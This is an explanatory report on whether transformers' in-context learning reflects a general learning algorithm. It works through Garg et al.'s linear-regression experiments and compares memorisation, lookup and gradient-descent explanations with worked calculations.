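# In-context learning as evidence for general-purpose learning algorithms inside transformers

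## What is in-context learning, and what is in dispute?

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to pick up a task from examples in its input and apply it to a new case, with no change to the network's weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine everything the network computes. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, brought the ability to wide attention with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters, though far smaller networks have it too. The whole input to such a model is its prompt. A short one might read:

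```
maison → house
chat → cat
pain → bread
chien →
```

A capable language model continues with "dog". The same model can also take numbers:

```
2 → 7
5 → 13
10 → 23
7 →
```

Here the hidden rule is "double it and add three", and the right continuation is 17. The completed lines are the in-context examples. The unfinished line holds the query, the new input whose output the model has to predict.

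The usual way to fit a program to a new rule is to run a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights until the errors on the examples shrink. In-context learning involves no parameter updates, which is how *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from supervised training. After the model produces 17, its weights are the same as before the prompt arrived. If the next prompt follows the rule "triple it and subtract one", the same weights have to produce answers by that rule instead. Nobody programmed a rule-finding routine into the network, so if it contains one, training produced it.

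But there may not be one. French words and their English equivalents are common in the text that language models train on, so the examples in the first prompt need only indicate that the task is translation. The number rule seems more like something the model would have to work out from the examples, though "double it and add three" is not rare in school textbooks. Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned new tasks "from scratch" or recognised tasks from its training. They suspected that the answer varied from task to task, with translation clearly learned in training and the unscrambling of words more likely to be learned from the prompt. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, still calls in-context learning poorly understood.

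### How a network with fixed weights can adapt

Almost all of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Once its weights are fixed, a transformer is a fixed function: a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers) goes in and a prediction of the next item comes out. What lets the function treat different prompts differently is attention, the operation at the centre of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). At each position in the sequence, attention scores how well that position matches itself and each earlier one, turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and outputs an average of vectors from those positions, weighted by the shares. In symbols, the output at position i is

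oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

where vⱼ is a vector that the network computes from position j, and the score sᵢⱼ is a scaled dot product of two further vectors, one from position i and one from position j. Training fixes the recipe for all these vectors. The shares aᵢⱼ come out differently for every prompt. A transformer stacks many such layers, with other layers in between that process each position by itself, so there is plenty of room for calculation between the prompt and the answer.

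Pretraining is the earlier phase that sets the weights. Language models are pretrained to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. In laboratory studies, models are usually pretrained to predict outputs in many prompts from many tasks, where a task is one particular function from inputs to outputs. Brown and colleagues describe pretraining and in-context learning as two nested loops, a structure called meta-learning. The outer loop changes the weights during pretraining, while the inner loop runs within a single prompt and changes only the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce an answer.

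Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, argue that the outer loop produces some inner loop whenever the earlier parts of a sequence help to predict the later parts. They would apply the term "in-context learning" to every such case, including following instructions and working out what a pronoun refers to. The dispute in this report is over the narrower case of a prompt made of input-output examples. Distinguishing the two loops identifies where the adaptation happens but leaves open what kind of adaptation it is, and Brown and colleagues say in a footnote that they chose their terms to stay neutral on this.

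### The laboratory version

Nobody can list all the tasks in a language model's pretraining text, so it is hard to be certain that a test task is new. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, got round this by training transformers from scratch on nothing but numbers. Their procedure, which many later studies copy with small changes, goes like this:

1. Draw a random function f from a function class, meaning a family of tasks. In the main experiment the class is all linear functions of 20 variables, f(x) = w·x, with each of the 20 entries of w drawn from a standard normal distribution. (The weight vector w defines the task. It has nothing to do with the weights of the network.)
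2. Draw random inputs, compute their outputs, and string everything together into a prompt (x₁, f(x₁), …, xₖ, f(xₖ), x_query).
3. Have the transformer predict the output after no examples, after one, after two and so on, and adjust its weights to reduce the squared error, averaged over all these predictions.
4. Repeat with fresh functions and fresh inputs, 64 prompts at a time, for 500,000 steps. Then freeze the weights and test on functions drawn anew.

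The network has 9.5 million parameters, far fewer than GPT-3, but the experimenters know every task in pretraining and the best possible answer to every test prompt.

They also get a definition that a model can definitely pass or fail. Let D_F be a distribution over the functions in a class F, and D_X a distribution over inputs. A model M learns the class F in context, up to an error ε, if

E[ ℓ( M(P), f(x_query) ) ] ≤ ε

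where ℓ is a measure of error such as the squared difference, and the average E runs over random prompts P, with f drawn from D_F and all inputs from D_X. The two distributions are part of the definition, and a good deal of the later argument turns on them. A model can pass for one pair of distributions and fail for another, even though the function class is the same in both.

*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025) therefore distinguishes two kinds of in-context learning. In-distribution learning requires accurate predictions when the functions, examples and query all come from the pretraining distributions. Distribution-independent learning requires accurate predictions for every function in the class and every possible query, given any set of examples that uniquely determines the function. Some very old methods meet this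 second requirement, although it may sound extreme.

One of them is least squares, the main benchmark in this field. It picks the weight vector ŵ that minimises the sum of squared errors on the examples, then predicts ŵ·x_query. With 20 unknowns and fewer than 20 examples, many vectors fit perfectly, and the minimum-norm version picks the shortest. Suppose there are two variables and one example, the input (1, 0) with output 3. Every vector of the form (3, anything) fits, and the shortest is (3, 0). For the query (0, 1) the method predicts 0, which is sensible because the example gives no information about the second variable. When the outputs contain no noise and the entries of w are standard normal, no other method has a lower expected squared error.

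If the outputs are noisy, fitting them exactly is a mistake, and ridge regression does better. It minimises the squared errors plus a penalty λ times the squared length of the weight vector, which gives

ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where the rows of X are the example inputs, y lists their outputs and I is the identity matrix. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, use this as their standard of optimal performance on new tasks. With noise of variance σ² and standard normal weight vectors, the best choice is λ = σ². As λ shrinks towards zero, ridge regression turns into minimum-norm least squares.

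To make errors comparable, Garg and colleagues divide the squared error by the number of variables, d. With standard normal inputs and weights, the average of (w·x)² is exactly d, so a model that always answers zero has an average normalised error of 1, and a model that predicts perfectly has an error of 0. Least squares on k noiseless examples has an average error of 1 − k/d until k reaches d, because k examples determine w along only k of its d dimensions. With ten examples and 20 variables, the lowest achievable average error is therefore 0.5.

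### Four explanations of the same success

If a frozen transformer predicts well on functions it never saw in pretraining, saying that it runs "a learning algorithm" is too loose an explanation. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) defines a learning algorithm as any mapping from examples and a query to a prediction that improves with more examples. That definition is reasonable, but some very crude procedures satisfy it. There are at least four possible explanations to distinguish.

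The crudest method is lookup, which finds a stored or displayed example similar to the query and copies its output, or averages the outputs of several such examples. Attention already computes a similarity-weighted average, so a transformer needs little else to do this. Garg and colleagues compared their transformer with nearest-neighbour prediction partly because that method might be easier for a transformer to encode than least squares.

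Task recall uses the examples only to pick out which task from pretraining is meant, and then applies that task. Raventós and colleagues give it an exact form. Let pretraining contain a finite list of weight vectors w₁, …, w_M. The predictor scores each of them by how well it fits the examples,

exp( −Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ² )

scales the scores to add up to one, and uses the average of the stored vectors, weighted by score. For a model whose pretraining draws on such a list, no predictor has a lower expected pretraining error. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, call it paradoxical that such models ever succeed on tasks outside the list, since perfect performance on the training objective means treating every prompt as an old task. (The setup of Garg and colleagues softens the paradox by drawing a new weight vector for every prompt, so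 that the list never closes.)

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) draws a related distinction between task recognition and task learning in language models. A model can recognize sentiment classification from film reviews next to the words "positive" and "negative", even without information about which label belongs to which review, but task learning requires that information.

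The remaining two candidates both learn new tasks from examples. A specialised learner handles new tasks only if they resemble those of pretraining, while a general-purpose learner also handles tasks well beyond the pretraining distribution. Studies differ on how far beyond. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, pretrain on linear functions whose weight vectors point into one region of space and test on vectors that point elsewhere. Kirsch and colleagues require a larger shift, such as learning to classify pictures of clothing after pretraining on handwritten digits. Least squares itself is general only within the linear functions, and it isn't expected to fit a decision tree.

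A toy case with one variable shows how the candidates can give different answers. Every task has the form y = wx, and the prompt contains the examples 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, with 10 as the query. Lookup copies the output of the nearest example and answers 6. A task-recall system that has stored only the slopes 2 and 5 picks 2, the better fit, and answers 20. A specialised learner pretrained on all slopes between 0 and 5 answers 30, which is correct, and so does a general-purpose learner. If the examples are instead 1 → 50 and 2 → 100, the general-purpose learner gives the correct answer, 500. Task recall picks slope 5 and answers 50. The specialised learner may well do the same, because if a predictor has ruled out every slope above 5, no examples can change that. Goddard and colleagues make the same point about the optimal Bayesian predictor for a restricted range of tasks, whose best guess stays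 tied to that range whatever the examples show.

| Explanation | New task like those of pretraining | Task unlike those of pretraining | More examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Rough, unless a very similar example is at hand | Just as rough when it copies from the prompt, useless when it copies from memory | Slow improvement, as closer neighbours turn up |
| Task recall | As good as the closest stored task | Wrong, often badly | Fast improvement until one stored task stands out, then none |
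| Specialised learner | Accurate | Error grows with distance from pretraining | Steady improvement on familiar kinds of task, a plateau on others |
| General-purpose learner | Accurate | Accurate | Steady improvement on both |

Most experiments start with the first column, but it does little to distinguish the two kinds of learner. Even task recall can do well there if the stored tasks are close enough together.

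Which explanation is correct determines what to expect when a deployed model receives input unlike anything in its pretraining. It might give a sensible answer, or a confident answer to a different, more familiar problem. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) adds that without understanding in-context learning, it is difficult to predict how a prompt might change a model's behaviour, including whether the prompt could bring out dangerous abilities or get past safeguards.

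### The argument for a learning procedure

The case that training really does put a learning procedure into the weights goes back mostly to Garg and colleagues. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. The inputs are too high-dimensional for memory to help. Forty inputs of 20 numbers each make a point in an 800-dimensional space, and a test prompt will practically never land near a prompt from pretraining.
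2. Nearest-neighbour prediction from the examples in the prompt does badly where the model does well.
3. The model survives changed test data, such as noise in the outputs or a query from a different region than the examples.
4. So the weights encode a procedure for learning from examples.

This is an argument by elimination. Premise 1 is meant to rule out stored prompts and, with some extra work on stored weight vectors, task recall. Premise 2 rules out copying from the prompt. That leaves the two kinds of learner, and only premise 3 helps decide between them. If premise 3 is weaker than it looks, the conclusion could still hold, but for a specialised learner, which would be a much less exciting finding.

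Garg and colleagues inferred from their first result only that the network had a good way of learning from prompts like those of its pretraining, and they took the tests with changed data to show "some generality". Others came to believe more strongly that transformers carry out something like gradient descent or least squares as they process a prompt. Naim and colleagues call this the "received view" and reject it as an account of how their own trained models behave. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) likewise objects to treating strong in-context regression as evidence of a generalisable procedure, because a shortcut that fits one distribution could produce the same scores.

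Least squares makes the disagreement testable, because its formula determines how its predictions change when the data change. If every output in the prompt is tripled, its prediction triples exactly, however unusual the new numbers are. A network that runs least squares must also triple its prediction, but one that only matches the predictions of least squares on prompts like those of pretraining might not.

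## Do high-dimensional inputs rule out memorisation?

Garg and colleagues trained a network with the GPT-2 design, with 12 layers and 8 attention heads per layer, on linear functions of 20 variables. A single consumer graphics card can train it in about seven hours. They started with an easier version of the problem, in which only 5 of the 20 input coordinates were non-zero and each prompt held 11 input-output pairs. Every 2,000 steps they added one non-zero coordinate and two pairs, until the problem reached full size. Training in 20 dimensions also succeeded without this schedule, but more slowly.

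On new functions, the network's average normalised error is 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. This is close to least squares, which reaches exactly 0 at 20 examples. An error of 0.0006 means missing the outputs by about 0.1, when they typically lie four or five units from zero. With fewer than 20 examples, when no method can be exact, the network's error falls about as fast as that of least squares.

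Pretraining took the network through 32 million prompts, each with its own weight vector, so there was plenty to memorise.

### Stored prompts and stored weight vectors

A prompt of 40 examples contains 800 input numbers, so the chance that a test prompt resembles a training prompt is "astronomically low", as Garg and colleagues put it. By a rough calculation, even the nearest of 32 million stored prompts would differ from the test prompt's inputs by almost nine tenths of the typical distance between two random prompts. It would be hardly more relevant than a prompt picked at random, so copying its answer would be useless.

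But input similarity is a poor test of whether two prompts pose the same problem, because prompts with entirely different inputs can come from the same weight vector w. A network that had stored w could use it on any inputs, and w has only 20 entries, not 800.

Garg and colleagues therefore made a second calculation, which favoured memorisation as much as possible. They assumed that the network had stored every weight vector from training and could always find the one closest to each test function's weight vector. Using a stored vector ŵ in place of the true w gives an average normalised error of ‖ŵ − w‖²/d. They drew 32 million random vectors, measured the distance from each of 500 test vectors to its closest neighbour among them, and repeated the test 20 times with fresh vectors. The average error was 0.216, hundreds of times the trained network's error.

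*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* also reports retraining the network on a fixed pool of weight vectors, with fresh inputs in every prompt. With a pool of 10,000, each vector comes up about 3,200 times, which gives the network ample opportunity to memorise it. Using the closest of 10,000 stored vectors would give an error of 0.505, but the network did about as well as the one that had seen 32 million. Even a pool of 1,000 vectors was enough for some in-context learning.

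Another series of runs used a fixed set of whole prompts, including their inputs. Training on a million distinct prompts brought the error close to that of the unrestricted network, and 100,000 were enough for partial success. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a sharp change of this kind in a much simpler, one-layer linear model. The model memorises its training prompts when there are too few of them, but the gap between its training and test error closes quickly as more are added.

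### Where 0.2 and 0.5 come from

The two bounds need no simulation. Subtracting one standard normal vector from another gives a vector whose entries are normal with variance 2. Its squared length is twice a chi-square variable with d degrees of freedom, which is the sum of d squared standard normal numbers. A single stored vector therefore has the normalised error

‖ŵ − w‖²/d = 2χ²_d / d

This averages 2, so answering with a random stored vector is twice as bad as always answering zero. With N stored vectors to choose from, the closest sits near the value that a fraction 1/N of all draws fall below:

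error of the closest ≈ (2/d) · q_d(1/N)

where q_d is the quantile function of the chi-square distribution. For d = 20 and N = 10,000 the quantile is 4.40 and the error 0.44. For N = 32 million they are 1.74 and 0.17.

Both results are slightly lower than the simulated ones. The shortcut treats the N distances as independent, but they are all measured from the same test vector, and a test vector far from the origin has few neighbours. For a test vector of typical length (squared length 20), the same quantile calculation gives about 0.53 and 0.22, close to what Garg and colleagues measured.

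The number of variables matters enormously, as the shortcut shows for three cases:

| Variables | Error of the closest of 10,000 | Error of the closest of 32 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.00000006 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

With two variables, a network that had memorised its training tasks would look like an excellent learner, and this test could not distinguish the two. With 50 variables, such a network would do only somewhat better than always answering zero. Once the error is small, it shrinks in proportion to N^(−2/d), where N is the number of stored vectors and d is the number of variables. Halving the error therefore takes 2^(d/2) times as many vectors: twice as many for two variables, 1,024 times as many for 20, and about 34 million times as many for 50. To reach an error of 0.0006 with 20 variables, a network would have to store more than 10³¹ vectors.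 The argument against memorisation is therefore strong, mainly because the task has 20 dimensions, and the 800 dimensions of the inputs add little to it.

### How much could the network store?

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style transformers on random sequences, where a model can improve only by memorising. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a network with 9.5 million parameters can store about 34 million bits. Ten thousand weight vectors, with 20 numbers each and 16 bits per number, take up 3.2 million bits, so they would fit easily. With 32 million vectors, the network would have room for only about one bit of each.

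How much a network can memorise also depends on repetition. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits per parameter for facts that appear 1,000 times in training and 1 bit for facts that appear 100 times. In the unrestricted run, each weight vector appeared once. These estimates come from sequences and facts rather than regression, so they may not apply exactly, but they would have to be too low by a very large factor for the network to have stored 32 million vectors.

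The run with 10,000 vectors is a better test than the unrestricted run, where the network could not have stored its tasks. With 10,000 vectors it probably could have, but its predictions were still much better than the closest stored task would allow.

### Blending stored tasks

Garg and colleagues' bound applies only to a network that picks a single stored weight vector. It is therefore not enough to support their conclusion that the network cannot be relying on memorised prompts or weight vectors, and that it encodes an algorithm for learning linear functions very different from those in its training. For example, suppose there are two variables, the stored vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the true vector is (½, ½). Each stored vector is off by a squared distance of ½, but their average is exactly right.

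The task-recall formula of Raventós and colleagues averages its stored vectors, but when the outputs have no noise, it gives nearly all the weight to the best-fitting vector and so does little better than picking one. A more even weighting might do better, but how much better depends on which weightings the network may use.

If the shares must be positive and add up to one, a blend cannot reach further in any direction than the furthest stored vector. A typical test vector has length √20, or about 4.47, but the furthest of 10,000 stored vectors reaches only about 3.85 in its direction. Even with the best possible shares, that shortfall alone leaves an error of about 0.02, roughly thirty times the unrestricted network's 0.0006. An exact error for the restricted network would settle the matter, but Garg and colleagues say only that it comes close to the unrestricted one.

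If stored vectors can be combined with any coefficients, including negative ones, 20 vectors are enough, because any 20 independent vectors in a 20-dimensional space can be combined to produce every other vector exactly. But the network then has to find the 20 coefficients from the examples, which is the original regression problem in different coordinates. A network that can solve it is learning the task from the prompt, whatever else it has memorised.

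Blending and learning are more similar than they sound. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes the weighted blend and ridge regression as Bayesian averages over possible tasks, the blend over the finite list seen in training and ridge regression over a continuous normal distribution. As the list grows, the blend approaches ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues tested whether a network's predictions follow the list or the continuous distribution, using functions of 8 variables. With few tasks in pretraining, transformers behave like the blend. Given enough tasks, their transformers clearly beat the blend on new ones. They also beat a smoothed version, which replaces each stored vector with a cloud of vectors around it, even when the clouds had the width that worked best. When the researchers raised the number of variables from 8 to 32, with about a million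 tasks in pretraining, the blend moved further and further from ridge regression while the transformer stayed close to it. These comparisons are much better evidence against blending than the size of the input space.

### A memory that handles new tasks

Turnbull and Simon study kernel regression, an even more literal kind of memory. It keeps every training prompt and predicts with a weighted sum of the new prompt's similarities to all of them. It works on new tasks even though no stored prompt is near the new one, contrary to the reasoning about empty space. With suitable weights, many faint similarities add up to a smooth function of the whole prompt, which can be accurate far from any stored prompt.

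With enough training prompts the first useful rule that emerges is very simple. For inputs of the size that Garg and colleagues use, and training tasks that average out to zero, it estimates the weight vector as

ŵ = (y₁x₁ + … + yₖxₖ) / (k + d + 1)

The rule multiplies each example input by its output, adds up the results, and shrinks the total. With k examples and d variables, it recovers a fraction k/(k + d + 1) of the right answer. For 40 examples and 20 variables this is 40/61, which leaves an error of 0.34. The next correction recovers about 0.22 more, which reduces the error to about 0.12.

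Garg and colleagues' network is far more accurate than this rule, so it isn't using it. It also uses its data more efficiently. By Turnbull and Simon's estimate, kernel regression needs about k²d²/2 training prompts to find the rule, or 320,000 for a problem of this size, and then has an error of 0.34. The transformer came close to its best performance with a million prompts.

Still, the example shows that a network with no similar prompt in memory need not be carrying out anything like the steps of least squares, since a smooth formula fitted to the training distribution can also handle new tasks. A formula with more corrections could come closer to least squares on the usual kind of prompt and still be badly wrong on others. The divisor k + d + 1 is right only for inputs of the usual size. If every input triples, and the outputs with them, the correct answer for the query also triples,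 but the rule's prediction grows 27-fold. Accuracy on familiar prompts can't distinguish such a formula from a general method, which is why tests with changed data matter so much.

### Why an image classifier is different

Neural networks in general face test inputs unlike anything in their training data. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, asked how often a new data point lies inside the convex hull of the training data, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all of it. If points are spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, a new point is likely to lie inside the hull only when there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d training points. For 800 dimensions, that is more than 10¹¹⁷ points.

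Real images behave similarly. In three standard image collections, the share of test images inside the hull fell to almost nothing long before the calculation included all the pixels. It stayed low when features from a trained network replaced the pixels. With 30 of the 512 features, the hull contained about 14 per cent of the test images of handwritten digits, and around 1 per cent or fewer of those in the two photograph collections. Image classifiers work well despite this, and nobody infers that they must contain a learning algorithm. Success on new high-dimensional inputs is therefore, by itself, evidence only of ordinary generalisation.

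In-context regression can look like image classification from the outside, because the network maps a long list of numbers (860 for a prompt with 40 examples and a query) to one number. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2024) tested multilayer perceptrons, plain networks without attention that take the whole prompt as one fixed-length input. With enough computing power, these came close to the best possible error on functions of 8 variables, even though each training prompt had a new weight vector. A general-purpose function fitter was therefore enough for prompts of up to 26 examples, but beyond that the perceptrons failed completely while transformers kept working.

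An image classifier and an in-context learner have to fit different kinds of function. A classifier should give the same picture the same label every time. In a regression prompt, the right answer for the same query may be 3 after one set of examples and −7 after another, and only the examples indicate which. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* describes this as constructing new predictors from labelled examples. This is literally true, because if the examples are held fixed while the query varies, the network's answers define a function that did not exist before the prompt. The network therefore contains a learning algorithm by the broad definition of Kirsch and colleagues, which requires only that predictions improve with more examples. An ordinary image classifier doesn't, because it receives no examples in its input to learn from.

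### The function that the network builds

Garg and colleagues examined this function directly. They fixed the examples, moved the query along a random line through the origin and plotted the network's outputs for three random prompts. With 20 or 40 examples, the outputs closely followed the true linear function. With 10 examples, they followed the linear function given by the projection of w onto the span of the example inputs. This projection keeps the components of w that the examples determine and sets the rest to zero.

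Garg and colleagues then computed the gradient of the network's prediction with respect to the query, which gives the rate at which the prediction changes with each coordinate of the query. For a true linear function w·x the gradient is w itself, so the network's gradient shows which weight vector it is using near that query. Across 1,280 random prompts, the gradient's direction aligns almost perfectly with that of w once there are at least 20 examples, and with that of the projection of w for any number of examples.

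On this check, a score of 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A network that answered with the closest of 32 million stored vectors would score about 0.9, or about 0.7 if it had stored 10,000. The simple rule from kernel regression would score about 0.8 with 40 examples. A network that copied the output of the nearest example would have a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because its answer stays constant until a different example becomes the nearest.

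The results with few examples are the hardest to explain as recall of stored tasks. After 10 examples in 20 dimensions, half the components of w are still unknown, and the best prediction leaves them out. A stored vector has components in every direction, so a network that picked one would respond to changes in the query along directions the examples don't cover, which the trained network ignores. A network that blended very many stored vectors could cancel out the unknown components, but to do that well it would have to behave much like least squares.

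The alignment score compares directions and ignores lengths, so a network whose answers were all half as large as they should be would get a perfect score. The low error rules this out for ordinary queries, and Garg and colleagues also tried queries of unusual size with the examples unchanged. The error hardly grew when they scaled the query to between a sixteenth and twice its length, and it rose slowly outside that range. Least squares with 20 or more noiseless examples would have stayed exact at any length.

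## What does beating nearest-neighbour prediction show?

A network can also work by lookup within the prompt, copying from similar examples, which requires no memory of pretraining. The nearest-neighbour baseline of Garg and colleagues works this way, and their transformer beat it easily. How much this result shows depends on how likely a transformer was to use lookup in the first place, and on how well lookup could have done on their problem.

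### Attention as a weighted vote

In 1964 the statisticians Nadaraya and Watson each proposed a smooth form of nearest-neighbour prediction, which goes by the name of kernel smoothing. Every example votes for its own output, and examples closer to the query have more weight:

ŷ = Σᵢ K(x_query, xᵢ) yᵢ / Σⱼ K(x_query, xⱼ), for instance with K(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / h)

The bandwidth h sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. When h is tiny, the prediction is the nearest example's output, and when h is huge, it is the plain average of all the outputs.

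This is the attention formula, except that attention measures similarity with a dot product instead of a distance. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls kernel smoothing an early precursor of attention. For inputs of equal length, the two measures can give the same shares, because ‖x − x′‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖x′‖² − 2x·x′ and only the last term differs between examples. For inputs of unequal length, the network has to supply the missing squared-length term by preprocessing. *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (2023) proves that an attention block can then reproduce the smoother exactly.

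Training can produce this solution too. *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proved that gradient descent can turn a single attention layer into a nearest-neighbour classifier. For regression, *In-Context Learning with Transformers* (Collins, Parulekar and colleagues, 2024) showed that pretraining makes the bandwidth narrow for functions that change quickly and wide when the outputs are noisy. Lookup is about the easiest thing for attention to do, so it was a sensible alternative explanation to test.

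### Induction heads

Lookup also occurs in trained language models. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which computes its own scores and its own average. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied induction heads, which search for an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and copy the token that followed it. If "Marie Curie" appeared earlier in a text and the current token is "Marie", an induction head makes "Curie" more likely. This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head adds to each position a record of the preceding token, so the position of "Curie" records that "Marie" came before it. The later head, at the second "Marie", searches for a position with that record and copies its token.

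The rule works for any pair of tokens, so even pure lookup can handle entirely new material. Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens, which it cannot have memorised, and then repeating it. They also hypothesise that similar heads can complete a pattern from one that only resembles it, and that this accounts for most in-context learning in large models. They studied 34 transformers during training. In small models, disabling the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational. The heads form in the same short stretch of training in which in-context learning improves sharply.

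### How well could nearest neighbours have done?

Garg and colleagues compared the transformer with two simple baselines. One averages the outputs of the n examples nearest to the query, with n = 3 in the comparisons they stress. The other, the averaging estimator, multiplies each example input by its output and takes the mean,

ŵ = (1/k) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

and then predicts ŵ·x_query. Both had far larger errors than the transformer, and Garg and colleagues concluded that it "encodes a more complex algorithm".

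But the nearest-neighbour baseline could hardly have succeeded. Copying the output of an example with input x gives an average normalised error of ‖x − x_query‖²/d. In 20 dimensions, two random inputs lie at a squared distance of 40 on average, so copying a random example gives an average error of 2. The nearest of 40 examples lies at about half that squared distance, so copying it gives an average error of about 1.0, which is no better than always answering zero.

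Averaging the three nearest examples cancels some of the mismatch and reduces the error to about 0.7. No number of neighbours gets it below 0.6, and kernel smoothing with the best bandwidth does about as badly. Halving the error of the single nearest neighbour would take a few hundred times as many examples. In one or two dimensions, where 40 examples cover the space well, nearest-neighbour prediction would have been a strong baseline.

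Three neighbours is also a strange choice if the baseline is meant to be a method that attention can carry out easily. Wu and Cao (2026), in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction...*, proved that a single attention layer cannot take a majority vote among the K nearest examples for odd K above 1, unless it can write out intermediate steps. Attention picks out the closest match well but is poor at selecting exactly the closest three. That limit doesn't apply to a 12-layer network, but it makes smoothing or a single neighbour a more natural comparison.

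### The averaging estimator is a step of gradient descent

Gradient descent, the standard way to fit a model, starts from a guess and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. For linear regression the loss on the examples and its gradient are

L(w) = (1/2k) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

∇L(w) = (1/k) Σᵢ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

At w = 0, the first term in the brackets is zero, so the gradient is −(1/k) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. One gradient descent step of size 1 from there gives (1/k) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, which is the averaging estimator. Garg and colleagues' second "simple" baseline is therefore the first step of a learning algorithm.

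Its error is easy to work out. Since yᵢ = w·xᵢ, the estimate equals Sw, where S = (1/k) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ. For standard normal inputs S is the identity matrix on average, and its random scatter around the identity produces an expected error of

E‖ŵ − w‖² / d = (d + 1) / k

With 20 variables and 40 examples, the averaging estimator's error is 21/40, or about 0.53. With 20 examples it is 1.05, slightly worse than always answering zero. The estimator would need about 35,000 examples to match the network's error of 0.0006.

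A step of size 1 is too long, though. The best size is k/(k + d + 1), which reduces the error to 0.34 and gives exactly the rule that Turnbull and Simon found emerging from kernel regression on stored training prompts. So a crude average, a step of gradient descent and a large memory of old prompts can all produce the same formula, and its success on a test would not show which one did.

Lookup and gradient descent are also closely related inside the transformer. Removing the exponential and the rescaling to shares turns attention into "linear attention", whose prediction Collins and colleagues write as Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀMx_query for some learned matrix M. Setting M to the identity divided by k gives the averaging estimator again. They also summarise earlier results that, for linear tasks, the best stack of ℓ such layers makes the same predictions as ℓ steps of a modified gradient descent. *Towards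 Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) uses kernels to extend the connection to ordinary attention.

The error falls quickly with more gradient steps. For large problems with twice as many examples as variables, t steps with the best step sizes fixed in advance leave an error of 1/(2ᵗ⁺¹ − 1). That is 1/3 after one step, 1/7 after two and about 0.0005 after ten, which is close to the trained network's error. This procedure is a learning algorithm by any ordinary definition, but its step sizes suit only prompts whose inputs have the usual spread. On other prompts it can fail badly, as one would expect of a heuristic. The argument by elimination depends on a clear distinction between learning algorithms and heuristics, which doesn't exist in this case.

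### Examples in one orthant, query in another

Garg and colleagues also ran a test designed to make lookup fail. For each prompt, they picked a random orthant, which is a region where every coordinate keeps a fixed sign, like a quadrant of the plane. They restricted all the example inputs to that orthant but drew the query from the whole space as usual. A 20-dimensional space has about a million orthants, so the query almost always lies in a different one from the examples.

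The network's error was 0.062 with 20 examples and 0.004 with 40, far below that of the three-nearest-neighbour baseline. Garg and colleagues took this as a sign that the network does not rely on "some variant of nearest neighbor search".

A short calculation supports them and also covers more than three neighbours. Averaging the outputs of several examples gives the same prediction as taking the output at the average of their inputs. If the weights in the average are positive, that average input stays in the examples' orthant. The query has the opposite sign in about half of its 20 coordinates, and in each of those it differs from the average by at least the size of its own coordinate. The expected error is therefore at least 0.5 for any number of examples and any method that sets such weights from the inputs alone.

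The table compares the methods' errors when there are 40 examples and 20 variables. Garg and colleagues measured the transformer's errors. The other errors are calculated, and some are approximate.

| Predictor | Ordinary prompts | Examples in one orthant |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 1 | 1 |
| Nearest example | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Three nearest examples | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Averaging estimator | 0.53 | 8 |
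| Gradient step of the best size for ordinary prompts | 0.34 | 3.6 |
| Trained transformer | 0.0006 | 0.004 |
| Least squares | 0 | 0 |

The averaging estimator does much worse here than nearest neighbours. Inputs from a single orthant all have a large component in the same direction, and S stretches that direction about 13-fold instead of leaving it unchanged. The ten-step method with fixed step sizes would do even worse, because every step would enlarge the error in that direction. The orthant test was designed to test for lookup, but its most useful result may be the evidence it gives against gradient descent with fixed step sizes. A network that still predicts well on this test must adjust to how the inputs in the prompt are spread, as least squares does through the matrix inverse in its formula.

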